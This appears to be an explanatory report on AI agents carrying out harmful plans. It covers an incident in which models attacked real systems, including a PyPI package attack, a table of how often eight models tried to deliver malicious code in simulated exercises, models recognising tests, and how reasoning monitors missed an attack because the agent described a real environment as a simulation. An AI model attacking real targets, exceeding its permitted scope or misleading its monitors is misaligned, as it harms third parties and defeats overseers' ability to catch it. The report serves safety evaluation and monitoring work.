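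Models' weak ability to act covertly is only part of the answer, however, because a plan can also succeed unnoticed when nobody is looking. This is common in offices where an agent handles thousands of routine tasks. Anthropic reports that the models in its own incidents never tried to hide what they had done, but one attack still went unnoticed for about seven months. The checks on the new monitors also cover only incidents whose features Anthropic already knew, which are easier to recognise than future ones.

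### What a test has to include

A test of whether an agent can carry out a harmful plan should account for everything that affects how well the agent uses its context. A better harness or a set of solved examples can greatly raise a model's score without changing its weights, as happened with the ARC-AGI-3 games and the grids of fruit. A low score in a plain setup is therefore only a lower limit on what the model can do. A firm's shared folders may well contain solved examples of the same tasks that an agent failed when tested without examples.

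Testers should use a harness at least as good as the one the agent will have in deployment. They should also repeat the test when someone adds memory, tools or a library of past cases, even if the model is the same. Results on several harnesses are more useful than a single score because they show how much of the agent's ability depends on things its owner controls.

Testing models at their full capability has its own dangers. The institute had allowed internet access to measure what the models could really do, which is how the exercise reached a real developer. It now requires testers to justify such access each time.

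Whether an agent would carry out such a plan is a separate question, and the tests before release gave little warning. According to Anthropic, the documentation for Mythos 5 described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected its description of the alignment risk from "low" to "very low". The incident at the institute began a month later. Anthropic has since explained that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. An agent whose conduct depends on context can behave well in every situation the testers thought of and still behave badly in one they did not.

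After the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and an unrelated third party offered a way to continue. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that third party, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
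| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harm or scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column helps predict how other models would behave. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 refrained mainly because it predicted that the attack would fail. A more capable model that reasoned the same way would attack more often. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in about three quarters of its runs, so its figure may be too low.

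Even if a model made no attacks in any test run, it may still attack occasionally. If it has a probability p of attacking in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no attacks in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 300, this chance falls below 5% only when p is above about 1%. So the data on Opus 5.5 are compatible with an attack in one run out of a hundred, which would be frequent for an agent that works on thousands of tasks a day. The runs also reused the same 100 scenarios, so they contain less information than 300 independent runs would.

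A model that can work out its environment from context can also work out that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in the test harder to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the later Claude models raised it much more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may explain why its newer models behave better, but the institute can't rule out that they were careful because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's attacks, by contrast, may overstate what it would do to a real target, because it correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

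Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad conduct as serious evidence when a model believes it is in a simulation, because models also believe this when they aren't in one. They cite OpenAI's figure that its models showed this belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Making tests more realistic isn't enough to settle how serious the evidence is. It would help to compare runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't, provided that the testers, not the model, decide which runs contain clues that it is being tested.

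### Plans that people can read

An overseer can stop a plan if they can read it before the agent carries it out. At present, models have to write out most long plans, because they look only a few steps ahead without written reasoning. In a scheme like the one against the software project, an agent has to keep track of what to try, what has failed and which identities to keep separate. Järviniemi and colleagues describe access to the model's written reasoning as crucial to understanding the incident.

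A monitor can read an agent's complete plan and still miss the danger if the agent's reasoning misdescribes the environment. Anthropic tested monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the PyPI attack. The model's reasoning showed every step, but it also falsely described the environment as a simulation in which nobody could be harmed, and the monitor accepted that description.

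A monitor needs information about the environment that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent writes that a server is part of the exercise, the monitor should check a list of servers that people have approved. A monitor that judges the action itself is also harder to mislead, because uploading a package to a public library has the same effect whatever the agent thinks the library is.

Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution about drawing any conclusions about a model from its text. In July, Anthropic stated that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their words alone. Its examination of hidden states gave weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than the model's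 internal state or inconsistent with it.

A plan that exists only in hidden states would be much harder to catch than a written one. Overseers would have to rely on probes and interventions, whose results are still hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) treats opaque reasoning as a capability that bears on risk. Models can plan only a short way ahead without writing, which limits the danger from elaborate schemes but not from simple ones. Deleting a set of records or forwarding a confidential email takes one action, and an agent can choose it without writing down why.

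The protection against elaborate schemes could also disappear. If large models sent information from their top layers back to the bottom, as some small networks already do, an agent could learn how an office works from its context and plan many steps ahead without writing any of this down.
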